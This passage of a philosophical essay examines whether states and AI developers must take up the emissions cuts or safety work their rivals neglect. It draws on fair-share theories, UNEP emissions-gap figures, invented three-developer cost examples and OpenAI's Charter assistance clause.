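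Finley also considers a case in which Italy rescues migrants at sea, Bulgaria rescues them at its land border, and France rescues nobody. Italy complains, and France responds by helping Bulgaria. This doesn't lighten Italy's work, but Finley thinks it meets the complaint, because France was free to choose between two equally good schemes. Similarly, B could answer A's complaint by paying for safety work of its own choosing. A could insist that B fund A's projects only if they were more urgent than the alternatives.

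L. Jonathan Cohen, an earlier defender of the fair-share view, worried that reliable helpers would tempt others to shirk. Finley replies that shirkers are still in the wrong when someone else does their work, but he leaves open whether reliable help would lead people to shirk.

### Horton's middle position

Murphy denies that a duty to take up slack is unfair in the standard sense. He says the duty applies equally to everyone, since each person must do their own share plus some of what others leave undone. Horton answers with a story about a prisoner, Jake, who agrees to do a month of extra work for extra rations. When the month ends, the warden demands another. Jake objects that this is unfair, and the warden replies that he treats every prisoner this way. The reply is no defence, because a person can treat everyone unfairly. Horton thinks a duty to take up slack is unfair for a similar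 reason. The burdens of a common task should fall on everyone who ought to contribute, and the duty shifts them onto those who do contribute.

Horton uses the appeal to fairness against Murphy. Complaints about fairness can be strong or weak, and we normally weigh them against whatever else is at stake. But Murphy's ceiling has the same force whether the extra work takes five minutes or ruins the person who does it. On Horton's account, Jane has only a weak complaint about having to save the second child, and the child's life easily outweighs it. The complaint gets stronger as the extra burden grows, and at some point it can justify stopping, even though more work would still do a lot of good.

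Finley sets this view against Karnein's, and some invented numbers show how the two differ. At $1 million a unit, the earlier limit of 60 units means that A could stop after spending $30 million beyond its own share if nobody were at fault for the missing work. Now suppose that each dollar A spends on work that B and C should have done counts as $1.50 toward that limit. A then reaches the limit after spending $20 million beyond its share, at 50 units. If each dollar counts as one dollar, as Karnein's view implies, A must go on to 60 units. Horton proposes no such multiplier, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure one.

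Kugelberg and Stemplowska note that, on most non-consequentialist theories, people must help only when the sacrifice is fairly small and the stakes for others are very high. Where both conditions hold, unfairness is unlikely to cancel the duty. It could still matter near the limit of what duty requires, where the sacrifice is already hard to justify. In this example, Horton and Karnein disagree about only 10 of the 50 missing units.

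### What A may refuse and what it may claim

Finley does not try to say how much slack a rescuer must take up, so the table applies the example's limit of 60 units to both his view and Karnein's.

| Position | What A owes | What A may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 30 units | All 50 missing units |
| Miller | 30 units as a matter of justice, and more as humanitarian help if the cost is reasonable | Any attempt to force it beyond 30 |
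| Karnein and Finley | 60 units | The last 20 missing units |
| Horton, with the $1.50 weighting | 50 units | The last 30 missing units |

Suppose A supplies 60 units, 30 more than its share, at an extra cost of $30 million. Karnein's view would let this count toward what B and C owe A. B left 20 units undone and C left 30, so a simple proportional rule would charge B $12 million and C $18 million. A would then have paid only for its own 30 units. But B and C would still have saved $8 million and $12 million by shirking, which together equal the cost of the 20 units that nobody has supplied. They owe that work to the people at risk, and they cannot settle the debt by paying A.

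A's claim to payment is weaker if A had less of a duty to do the extra work. If Murphy is right, A had no such duty, and B and C can say that A chose to do the work. They cannot say this if Karnein is right, because A would have been wrong to refuse. Miller's view falls in between, since A had a moral reason to help but nobody could have made it do so.

Instead of money, A could fairly ask B and C to count its extra 30 units toward its share of next year's work. But if B and C shirk again, that credit would not excuse A from helping the people at risk, who would need help as much as before. A can also object if B and C present all 70 finished units as the industry's joint achievement, since A supplied 60 of them.

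Finley's account lets A criticise both rivals on its own behalf as well as the public's. C is more to blame than B, because C did nothing and B did a third of its share. Finley suggests that people who take up slack may be especially well placed to hold shirkers to account, though he also considers having to complain another unfair burden. B and C would be in a poor position to criticise A for stopping at 50 units when it owed 60, but the people at risk could reasonably do so.

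A has no obvious court in which to press these claims. Until B and C choose to pay, or a law makes them, A has to fund the whole $30 million itself. It should therefore ignore any expected repayment when deciding how much extra work it can afford.

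## The same dispute among states over climate change

Philosophers have had the same argument about climate change, over whether states must make up the cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that other states fail to make. Safety work has no common unit, but emissions are measured in tonnes, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an estimate of the shortfall every year.

### The emissions gap

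The emissions gap is the difference between the emissions that states' pledges would produce and the level that would keep warming within a chosen limit. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states set that limit at well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and promised to try for 1.5°C. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to a UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Even if every country met its pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes too high for a good chance of staying below 2°C, and 16 billion tonnes too high for the most ambitious path still open, on which warming would probably peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to about 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires a 45% cut between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges amount to 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

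Many states will also miss their pledges. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP expects only six members of the G20, a group of major economies, to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. India is one of the six, but its emissions will probably still rise because its target limits them only relative to the size of its economy. A state that sets its own target can therefore meet it while its emissions grow.

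Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that, according to UNEP, this far exceeded the increase in any other country. A year earlier, UNEP had estimated that the rest of the world would have to cut an additional two billion tonnes a year to make up for American emissions, according to Qazinform's *World ‘very likely’ to exceed 1.5C climate goal in next decade*. The dispute is over whether other states are obliged to make those additional cuts.

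Some of the gap is slack left by states that do less than their fair share, but some may exist because the states that consider themselves willing have also pledged too little. Caney (2016) points out in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* that the Paris Agreement let each state determine its own contribution instead of allocating responsibilities. So nobody can say officially how much of the 16 billion tonnes is slack, or which states have done enough to complain about it.

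### Schwenkenbecher's case for covering the gap

*Bridging The Emissions Gap* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) argues that capable states must do more than their fair share. At the time, UNEP put the emissions gap for 2020 at 8–13 billion tonnes, and Schwenkenbecher assumed that no single state could close it at an acceptable cost. A willing state could do less than its fair share until others cooperated, do exactly its fair share, or do more.

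A state can have reason to do less when others shirk, since refusing to contribute can punish them or signal that the good will be provided only if everyone contributes fairly. Several governments made their 2020 emissions targets partly conditional on what others did. Australia promised a 5% cut from its 2000 level regardless, up to 15% if there was a moderate global agreement, and 25% if there was an ambitious one. The European Union promised 20%, or 30% if other countries made similar commitments. Schwenkenbecher thinks it is wrong to hold back when the stakes are high and the tactic will probably fail. Holding back can also backfire, because each refusal gives other states a reason to refuse.

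A state also cannot excuse inaction by saying that acting without the others is pointless. Schwenkenbecher imagines a heavy armoire that takes four people to lift. If only three turn up, none of them has a duty to lift a corner, although they must find another way to help if the armoire is crushing someone. Emission cuts have no such threshold, because every tonne makes some difference. A willing state can also develop technology that makes cuts easier elsewhere, help meet the conditions other states have attached to their higher targets, and show that a low-carbon economy is possible.

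These points support a state doing its fair share, but not more. Schwenkenbecher argues for doing more on the grounds that the harm from warming is both unjust and irreversible. Warming will do most harm to poor people and future generations, who did least to cause it. A shirking state that starts cutting emissions in ten years cannot undo the warming it has added by then. If it could, willing states would have the option of pressing it to do its share later instead of doing that work themselves. Schwenkenbecher concludes that willing states can only choose between covering some of the gap and leaving it open.

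Later events support what she says about irreversibility. UNEP concluded in 2026 that states have lost the chance to keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit, and that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. But the choice she describes is too narrow. A government can put some of its money into extra cuts and some of its diplomatic effort into pressing the shirkers. Even if that pressure takes two years to work, it still prevents a good deal of warming.

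Schwenkenbecher accepts that it is unfair for willing states to take up the slack left by others. The stronger complaint is that they bear an extra burden they would not bear if every state had done its part. A weaker complaint is that a state which does more than its share falls behind the shirkers. A state that does exactly its share also falls behind them, so this complaint would excuse every state from acting as soon as one shirked. Schwenkenbecher replies that fairness matters but that other considerations outweigh it when the danger is imminent and the loss permanent, provided that the willing states do not suffer a greater unfairness than the victims of warming.

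Her conclusion therefore depends on how much the extra cuts cost. She cites a plan to supply Australia with zero-carbon electricity and other stationary energy, which would cost the equivalent of 3% of national output over ten years. Her best reason to think such costs are bearable is that every state will eventually have to bring its emissions close to zero, so a state that takes up slack pays sooner than it otherwise would. It can also sell its technology to the states that follow. She also cites the economist Nicholas Stern, who estimated that action would cost around 1% of world output a year and inaction at least 5%. His estimate helps her less because it compares costs and benefits for the whole world, and a state that pays for more than its share gets only part of the benefit.

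In one of her replies to Murphy, Schwenkenbecher suggests that the emissions gap is closer to a one-off emergency, where his limit may not apply. That reply is weaker now because the gap has persisted. The 2020 deadline passed, UNEP now calculates the gap for 2035, and its 2026 report was the seventeenth. A state that accepted the argument in 2013 would have faced it again every year since. Schwenkenbecher limits the duty to what a state has the capacity to do and says that fairness should be restored in the long run, but this has not yet happened for willing states.

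### Whether extra cuts achieve anything

In *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, Hohl and Roser (2011) had already defended a similar view. They argue that because dangerous climate change violates human rights, willing states have a reason, though not by itself a conclusive one, to make up for others' failures. They respond to two objections. They grant that it is unfair for some states to step in for others, but deny that the unfairness is decisive when others are not doing their part. According to Schwenkenbecher, they also argue that at least some countries could cut emissions by more than their fair share without an excessive burden.

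The other objection is that extra cuts are ineffective. If a willing state stops buying oil, the world price falls and other countries may burn some of the oil it would have used. A government may also relax its own policy if another state makes up the difference. The economist Michael Hoel modelled how a unilateral cut can lead other countries to emit more. Hohl and Roser reply that the objection lacks empirical support.

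The objection also succeeds only if the effect is very large. Suppose a state cuts ten million tonnes beyond its share, and other countries respond by emitting four million more. Total emissions still fall by six million tonnes, though each tonne removed costs about two-thirds more than it seemed to. That might take the state past the limit of what morality can require, but the effort would be pointless only if the other countries emitted the full ten million.

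Even then, Hohl and Roser argue, a state could take up the slack in other ways. Schwenkenbecher mentions helping other states to reduce their emissions. She adds that if no willing country's cuts had any significant effect, it might be right to invest only in adaptation, which means protecting people from the effects of warming, for example with flood defences. So to escape the duty, a state has to show that every affordable way of fulfilling it fails, not just one.

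### Emitting as a harm

Hohl's *Climate Justice*, a conference abstract about individuals, gives a different reason to doubt the standard objections that taking up slack is unfair or too demanding. Philosophers usually raise these objections about duties of aid, such as giving to famine relief. Hohl argues that cutting emissions is better understood as a duty not to harm people or violate their human rights. If so, the objections may not apply.

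Her point is strongest against a state that emits more than its fair share. A factory owner who poisons a river cannot excuse himself by saying that the factory upstream does the same, or that clean disposal is expensive. The implications for a state that already keeps to its share are less clear. Suppose the atmosphere can safely absorb 100 units, and ten equal states may emit 10 each. Five emit 20 each and use up the whole 100. The other five emit 10 each, bringing the total to 150.

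On one view, the five shirkers cause the harm, because they emitted the 50 units that nobody was entitled to emit. The five compliers harm no one, so any further cuts they made would be aid to the shirkers' victims, and the objections about unfairness and burden apply again. On the other view, a unit of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the compliers are now contributing to the harm and must cut below 10 units. Stemplowska's poisoned glass example supports the second view, since someone else's wrongdoing makes an innocent act dangerous in that case too. But it is easy to refrain from passing a glass, whereas a state that cut its emissions to zero overnight would have to shut down hospitals. The burden must therefore count for something even when the duty is not to harm.

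Paying for another country's emissions cuts or flood defences is aid on either view, unless the payment compensates people for harm the paying state has done. Hohl's point therefore weakens the objections more when a state takes up slack by cutting its own emissions than when it does so in the other ways she and Roser recommend.

Bourban, in *Mitigation Duties*, also warns against relying too heavily on the distinction between duties not to harm and duties to aid. People usually regard the first as stricter, but to stop emitting, a state has to take a lot of action, such as replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy. Bourban reports Lichtenberg's argument that when very many people contribute to a harm, the same effort may do more good as aid than as restraint.

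### Caney's two questions

Caney separates two questions that non-compliance raises. The Responsibility Question is what agents should do when others do not fulfil their climate duties. The Governance Question is whether to keep or change decision-making processes such as the UN talks, which seek agreement among 197 parties. The questions overlap because one of an agent's duties may be to work for better institutions. But someone could think that willing states have a duty to cut emissions further and that the UN talks should continue unchanged.

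On the Responsibility Question, Caney begins with the case where everyone complies. A theory of justice then gives potential victims the protection they are owed and divides the work fairly among those who must provide it. When some agents fail to do their part, either others do more than their fair share or the victims go without some of that protection. A state that stops at its fair share therefore leaves the victims to bear the shortfall, and it needs a reason for doing so.

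Caney lists six possible responses. The developer's column adds rough equivalents for developer A.

| Response | Among states | For developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a lower target | Settle for more warming | Accept less testing than the danger calls for |
| Take on others' duties | Cut emissions further | Fund research that rivals neglect |
| Burden third parties | Build dams that displace local people | Publish a test that protects most users but could help a few attackers |
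| Let victims burden the shirkers | Permit victims to take steps that would normally be wrong | Support people who leak a rival's hidden safety problems |
| Compromise other ideals | Flood a place of great natural value | Work with a partner it would normally refuse |
| Change the incentives | Subsidise clean technology | Lobby for a common rule |

Caney denies that one response is right for everyone. Further emissions cuts might be right for a wealthy American, but it would be implausible to ask a Bangladeshi villager to make cuts. Agents must also consider what they are in a position to do and how their choice affects other things that matter. For example, a tax on the carbon emitted in transporting goods could price African farmers out of foreign markets, and biofuel crops may have raised food prices. If Caney is right, Schwenkenbecher's argument shows that a willing state should do something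 about the shortfall, but not that it should do the same work the shirkers neglected.

UNEP's change of yardstick in 2026 resembles the first response in the table. Its 2025 report measured the gap to 1.5°C against a path on which cuts began in 2020. The gap in 2035 would have been 25 billion tonnes against that path, but it is 16 billion against the new one. The change of path alone lowered the figure by 9 billion. UNEP made the change because the old path had become impossible, and it says the new one still fits the Paris goal. But people will live through decades of extra warming as a result, so the victims bear the shortfall, as in Caney's account.

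### What willing states have done

By October 2026 Mexico was the only G20 member to have strengthened its 2030 target, although all the others except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States had submitted plans for 2035. In November 2025 ten members had submitted or announced targets for 2035, but none of them had strengthened its 2030 target, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). Other states have therefore had less than a year to follow Mexico, which is a short time. It is also unclear whether Mexico meant to make up for anyone else, or whether its new target exceeds its fair share, so the case is weak evidence about slack-taking.

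The European Union was the only one of the six largest emitters to reduce its emissions in 2024. Its motives were mixed, since it invested in renewable electricity and efficient appliances partly in reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026). It had earlier offered to cut emissions 30% by 2020 to encourage an agreement, but the offer had not brought one about when Schwenkenbecher wrote. Governments were then planning a treaty that would not take effect until 2020.

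The Trump administration, by contrast, justified leaving the Paris Agreement by saying that the international system imposes unfair burdens on Americans. The philosopher Henry Shue, whom Schwenkenbecher quotes, distinguishes refusing to do more than one's fair share until others have done theirs from refusing to do even one's own share. Someone who accepts the fair-share view can defend the first refusal but not the second. UNEP believes that American resistance has weakened commitments elsewhere, according to *UNEP says emissions must nearly halve by 2035 to limit global warming* (2026). If so, shirking has spread more visibly than Mexico's example, though experiments on leadership are a better test than a few national histories.

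### How far the comparison holds for developers

AI developers, like states, face a shared hazard. A disaster that one company causes could harm people everywhere, including its rivals' customers. Schwenkenbecher's argument from irreversibility applies fully to a developer that expects a disaster from which humanity could not recover. In both cases, a few large actors matter most. The G20 countries, excluding the African Union, produce 76% of the world's emissions, and there are even fewer frontier developers. One careful developer can therefore make a noticeable difference, but its rivals can also see exactly who is doing the safety work they neglect.

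Nobody can force the United States to cut its emissions, but a government can force AI developers in its territory to test their models. A careful developer may therefore still be able to press for its shirking rivals to do their own safety work, an option Schwenkenbecher thinks willing states have lost. That depends on whether a law could take effect before the danger arrives.

A company can also go bankrupt, whereas a state that spends too much on emissions cuts may lose exports and jobs but will still exist and be able to raise taxes. Suppose the 90 units of safety work are needed every year, and supplying 60 of them bankrupts developer A after the first year. With B supplying 10 units a year and C none, the industry supplies 70 units in the first year and 10 in each of the next two, or 90 in total. If A had supplied only its fair share of 30 each year and survived, the three-year total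 would have been 120. This gives A a reason to stay solvent, but not to stop at 30 units if it can afford more.

Schwenkenbecher's reassurance that those who take up the slack are only paying early also applies less well to companies. A will need some of the neglected research for its own later models, so paying for that research now adds little to its long-run costs. But A will never need tests that are useful only for C's models, so paying for those is an added cost.

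A can share research more easily than a state can share emission cuts. When Mexico cuts a tonne, every country benefits, but the others still have just as much of their own to cut. If A publishes a safety method, its rivals can use it too, so one payment for the research might replace three. That makes it cheaper for A to do the safety work its rivals neglect.

But an emission cut reduces warming even if other countries ignore it, while A's method protects C's users only if C adopts it. The closest climate parallel to a published method is clean technology. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios projected, and a government with no interest in the climate may still buy solar panels if they are the cheapest source of power. C would have a similar reason to adopt A's method if it made C's product cheaper or more reliable. If the method only reduced the risk to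 outsiders and cost C money, publishing it would do little to take up C's slack.

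## Whether a developer that adds to the risk owes more than a bystander

Unlike the passer-by at Singer's pond, who did not push the child into the water, a frontier developer builds models that add to the danger that safety work reduces. It may also owe more than a bystander because it can do the work cheaply, profits from the race to build better models, or promised to help.

Philosophers developed their arguments about such duties from cases involving refugees, polluters and airlines. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* is about AI developers, but it covers what competition law should let them do together, not what one of them owes when the others refuse. Any answer for developer A therefore has to start from the older cases.

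### Harm and the poisoned glass

Although a rescuer who cannot afford another rescue may stop, a manufacturer must not sell a product that it cannot afford to make safe. The 60-unit limit in the earlier example therefore does not apply to harm that A's own models would do. If A's newest model could help an amateur make a weapon, and preventing this would cost $70 million, A must pay or keep the model off the market, even if it thinks the cost is too high.

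A owes this much whatever its rivals do, but their conduct can add to what it owes. In Stemplowska's example, you may not pass on a glass once someone else has poisoned it. Similarly, suppose a criminal needs two pieces of information to break into a hospital's computers. A's model supplies the first, which is harmless alone and useful to honest engineers. C's model supplies the second because C skipped the safety work that would have prevented this. A's product now contributes to break-ins, although A has not changed it.

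A can avoid this by no longer supplying the first piece of information. To go on supplying it, A must make that safe, perhaps by paying to repair the weakness in the hospital's computers. Suppose 12 of C's 30 missing units concern dangers to which A's products now contribute. The argument from harm then requires A to supply those 12 or withdraw the products. For the other 18, A is still a bystander. If A loses customers through C's fault, it has a complaint against C, but that does not entitle A to go on contributing to the break-ins.

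Whoever passes the glass hands the poison straight to the victim, but C's own decision would often stand between A's act and the harm. If A publishes a training method and C uses it to build a model without safeguards, A is more like a shopkeeper who sold a knife to an attacker. We blame the shopkeeper if he knew what the customer intended, but not if he had no reason to suspect it. If A has publicly criticised C's safety record, it can hardly say that it suspected nothing.

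Some philosophers would go further and hold A accountable for C's harm simply because both are in the same race. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are each accountable for what the others do, whatever difference their own part made. In *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, Stephanie Collins rejects this for large or scattered groups. She imagines two people on opposite sides of the Earth who each intend to bring about a socialist revolution with whoever else wants one. If one of them hurts somebody, the other did not do it. In the same way, A does not become responsible for C's accidents just because both want to build the best model, so A's duty has to come from what A contributes.

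Sometimes nobody in a group does enough wrong to have a duty to remedy the harm the group caused, even though someone ought to remedy it. Collins calls this a "collective duty gap". Her main example is the Air New Zealand jet that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people. The official inquiry blamed the airline's procedures more than the individuals who made the mistake. Climate change leaves a similar gap, because each driver's emissions are tiny. Frontier developers are few and each adds noticeably to the danger, so the argument from harm, which Hohl also applies to emissions, will usually show that at least one of them is responsible. It could still fail if each developer cut a week of testing to keep up with the others and each cut was defensible.

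### Ability and benefit

Suppose a unit of safety work costs company A $500,000, because it already has a good testing team, and costs companies B and C $1 million each. If each company does 30 units, the total cost is $75 million. If A does all 90, it is $45 million. So A should do the work, but that doesn't mean A should pay for all of it. The fairest arrangement might be for each company to pay $15 million.

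If B and C refuse to pay, A's skill matters more. The earlier limit of 60 units assumed a price of $1 million each, or $60 million in total. At half that price, A could do all 90 units for $45 million and stay within the limit. On the slack-taking view, then, a more capable developer owes more work for the same sacrifice. Murphy could answer that A should stop after spending the $15 million it would have paid if everyone had cooperated, which buys 30 units at A's price.

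Ability seems a poor reason for singling out A. Collins imagines that the Australian airline Qantas had far more money than Air New Zealand and gained many of its passengers after the Erebus crash. She thinks it would still be wrong to conclude that Qantas must support the victims' families. Ability and benefit can both assign the duty to an outsider. A chip maker or a pension fund may be richer than any AI developer, and if wealth were enough, it would owe the most safety work.

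But Collins's example is about compensation after the crash. If some passengers had survived on the ice and only Qantas had an aircraft near enough to reach them, Qantas should have sent it, whoever caused the crash. Safety work that prevents a disaster is more like the rescue flight than the compensation, so A's expertise does give it a reason to act. After an accident that C caused, A would not owe C's victims money merely because A was richer.

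The Qantas case also helps show when a developer owes something because it benefits from a rival's neglect. If customers leave C after an accident and come to A, A has gained from C's neglect without doing anything wrong, and it is hard to see why it should owe anything for that. A's position is different if it profits from the conditions that let C be careless. Suppose no law requires tests before release, and A earns an extra $8 million by launching a model earlier than such a law would allow. A could spend that $8 million on safety work and be no worse off than if the law had bound everyone. Even Murphy's compliance condition seems to allow demanding this of A, if we measure A's burden by its cost, since A would bear the same burden as under full compliance.

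B and C have usually gained more from neglect than A has. At $1 million a unit, B saved $20 million by shirking and C saved $30 million, and they can use the savings to undercut A's prices. Benefiting from neglect is therefore a better reason to complain about the companies that shirk than to ask more of the one that doesn't.

### How the measure changes the share

In the first version of the three-developer example, A, B and C were equal in size, so each owed 30 of the 90 units. Now suppose that A earns 50% of the three companies' revenue, B 30% and C 20%. If shares follow revenue, A owes 45 units, B 27 and C 18. The total shortfall is still 50 units, but A now owes 15 of them because it supplied only 30.

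On the fair-share view, A must now supply 15 more units before it can stop. On the slack-taking view, A still owes 60 units, the most that morality can require of it in the example, so only its claims on the others change. If A supplies all 60, it has done 15 units of its rivals' work instead of 30, and can ask B and C for $15 million instead of $30 million.

The table adds two other measures, which give different answers. Their figures are invented. In the third row, C's models create 50% of the danger, B's 30% and A's 20%. In the last row, C belongs to a large advertising company, and its share is based on the whole company's revenue, which is 84% of the total.

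| Measure | A's share | B's share | C's share | A's position after supplying 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 | Exactly its share |
| AI revenue | 45 | 27 | 18 | 15 short |
| Danger created | 18 | 27 | 45 | 12 over |
| Whole company's revenue | 9 | 5.4 | 75.6 | 21 over |

Danger is the measure closest to the argument from harm. It also rewards a developer for making its own models safer by lowering its share of the common work. But nobody can yet measure how much of the total danger comes from each company's models, and each company would prefer a low estimate for its own. Revenue is easier to check, but it is a rough guide to a company's ability to contribute, since the company with the highest revenue may also be losing the most money. The last row is realistic, because Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams both belong to companies that earn most of their money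 from advertising.

An equal split would be hardest on small companies. A fourth developer with 2% of the industry's revenue would owe 22.5 units under an equal split, but 1.8 if shares followed revenue. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, but a large developer's proposal for equal shares would be a good example of what he describes.

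Developers also know little about what their rivals do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position cannot calculate B's shortfall under any measure. But it can calculate its own share under several measures, and it should be wary of claiming to have done enough if the claim depends on choosing the most flattering one. In the example, A could safely claim to have done enough only after supplying 45 units.

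### What OpenAI promised

A developer can also take on duties by making promises. OpenAI's Charter contains an unusual one. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company worries that the last stage of the race to AGI could leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

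This clause applies only when a careful rival is ahead, so it would not make OpenAI do a careless rival's safety work. If C were about to build AGI without proper tests, a company bound by the clause would owe nothing under it. If A were ahead and B were bound by the clause, B would have to stop competing and help A, which might produce B's missing 20 units and more. The company bound by the clause also decides whether a rival is careful enough to qualify, and it has a commercial interest in finding that none is.

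Another commitment in the Charter comes closer to a promise to do the work that rivals neglect. OpenAI says it is committed to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to getting other developers to adopt it. Read literally, this commitment is not limited to OpenAI's fair share. If making AGI safe takes 90 units of research and rivals supply 10, OpenAI has promised the other 80. OpenAI could reply that it only meant to contribute to the research, and the wording is loose enough to allow that.

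It is not clear whether the assistance clause still guides OpenAI. The Charter dates from April 2018, and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, compared stored copies and found that its text had not changed since at least March 2019. But on 26 April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the clause. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that the company expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise.

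Altman did not say that the new principles replace the Charter, however, and OpenAI's website still carried the full clause on 24 June 2026. He also promised that the company would be open about when, how and why its principles change, but gave no reason for leaving the clause out. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which allowed the company to restructure, requires OpenAI to publish the Charter and can be ended only if both sides consent, so OpenAI could not easily delete the promise. But the agreement has no term about helping a rival, so it requires OpenAI to publish the promise but not to keep it. Morally, the promise stands until OpenAI openly withdraws it, and anyone who joined the company because of it could still complain afterwards.

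The Charter is a one-sided promise, whereas Collins's account concerns people who commit themselves to each other. Two friends who tell each other that they will cut their emissions can then hold each other to it and expect some help. If one takes up cycling and gets a puncture, the other should help mend it. Collins thinks this support extends to accidents. Suppose Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts. Bert wheels his piano away carefully but drops it on Anne's foot, and he cannot pay her hospital bill. On Collins's account, Charles should help pay it even if Anne is not in dire need, so the account covers cases in which Stemplowska's would not apply.

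Developers sometimes seem to exchange commitments in this way, as when Altman said that OpenAI would match Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators. Collins's test is whether a reasonable observer would conclude that an exchange had taken place, and whether the parties would admit it if they thought about it honestly. But her account covers only harm that results from *reasonable* efforts toward the shared aim. A friend who recklessly runs over a child while cycling cannot expect you to share the burden. Likewise, A might owe help if B tested a model carefully and it hurt people anyway, but A would owe nothing on this ground if B had skipped the tests. Exchanged commitments therefore entitle A to hold B to its word, but they do not support a duty to do the work that careless rivals neglect.

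### Whether developers have a joint duty to divide

Collins also doubts that unorganised groups can leave slack. She distinguishes group agents, such as airlines and states, which have their own procedures for making decisions, from groups such as "polluters" or "the affluent", which do not. She argues that only agents can have duties to act, because only agents can act. Polluters as a group therefore have no duty to prevent climate change, so no polluter has a fair share of that duty to exceed or fall short of. Collins calls talk of taking up slack in such groups a category error. In her view, each member ought to do whatever is valuable enough and not too demanding.

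If this is right about AI developers, the 90 units measure how much safety work the world needs, but they are not a joint duty that A, B and C can divide. This is worse for the fair-share view than for the slack-taking view. Murphy and Miller both start with a group's duty and divide it among the members. Without a group duty, A cannot justify stopping at 30 units by saying that the rest belongs to its rivals. A can still complain that B and C each failed in duties of their own, but not that they left it their share of a common task.

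The developers are partly organised through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary scheme for sharing information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum can make decisions, so it can have duties, such as spending its fund well. If one member stopped paying what it owed the fund, the others could take up its slack in Collins's sense. But the list did not include xAI, and a voluntary scheme gives the forum no power to tell a member to carry out 27 units of testing.

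OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may be moving towards closer cooperation on safety. They have discussed the subject since July 2026, when Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The talks appeared to be about safety work, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. In September, Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models.

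That agreement would give each company a definite job, and therefore a share, but it would bind only two companies and cover only models already on sale. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the whole industry in November 2026. According to InfoCom's report, the proposal left open who would enforce the limits. Companies that endorse the same standards but decide separately how to apply them are still not a group agent. A standards body that could allocate work among its members would come much closer to being one.

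Joining such a body would give A a share, but would not excuse A from doing more. Collins thinks that members of a group agent can have a duty to take up the slack, and she rejects the objections that this is always unfair or too demanding. Someone could also reply that shares do not require an organisation. Finley's three rescuers each had a fair share of two children because that is how many each would save under a fair plan, though no organisation had assigned it. Collins could accept that share as a benchmark for judging who has been unfair to whom, while denying that the three have a joint duty.

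### A's own models and A's survival

A has other claims on its money, and the safety of its own models comes first. Causing harm is harder to excuse than failing to prevent it, and A and C cannot test each other's unreleased models. If A had to choose between looking for dangerous faults in its next model and funding research that B neglected, it should look for the faults.

A could use this priority to avoid its other obligations. Suppose the limit of 60 units already allows for testing the models A now sells, and A then decides to launch another model, which needs $20 million of testing. If that cost counts toward the limit, A has room for only 40 units of common work, which is less than its revenue share of 45. A would escape part of its share by launching a product for profit. The testing is a cost of the launch, like the computing power, and A should not launch the model unless it can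 pay for both.

A also needs to survive, and some developers think they must lead as well. OpenAI argues in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have an effect on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. By this reasoning, A could spend $30 million on a better model instead of on 30 units of slack and call it a contribution to safety.

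The claim can be roughly checked. Suppose A hopes a stronger position will help it persuade a government to make B and C supply their 50 missing units. Spending the $30 million on that position would have to raise the chance of such a law by 60 percentage points to match the 30 units A could have supplied directly. If the law lasted ten years and the shortfall stayed the same, 6 points would be enough. Nobody knows the real figure, and A gains commercially from assuming a high one. A's claim would be more believable if A said in advance what it expected its influence to achieve, and by when.

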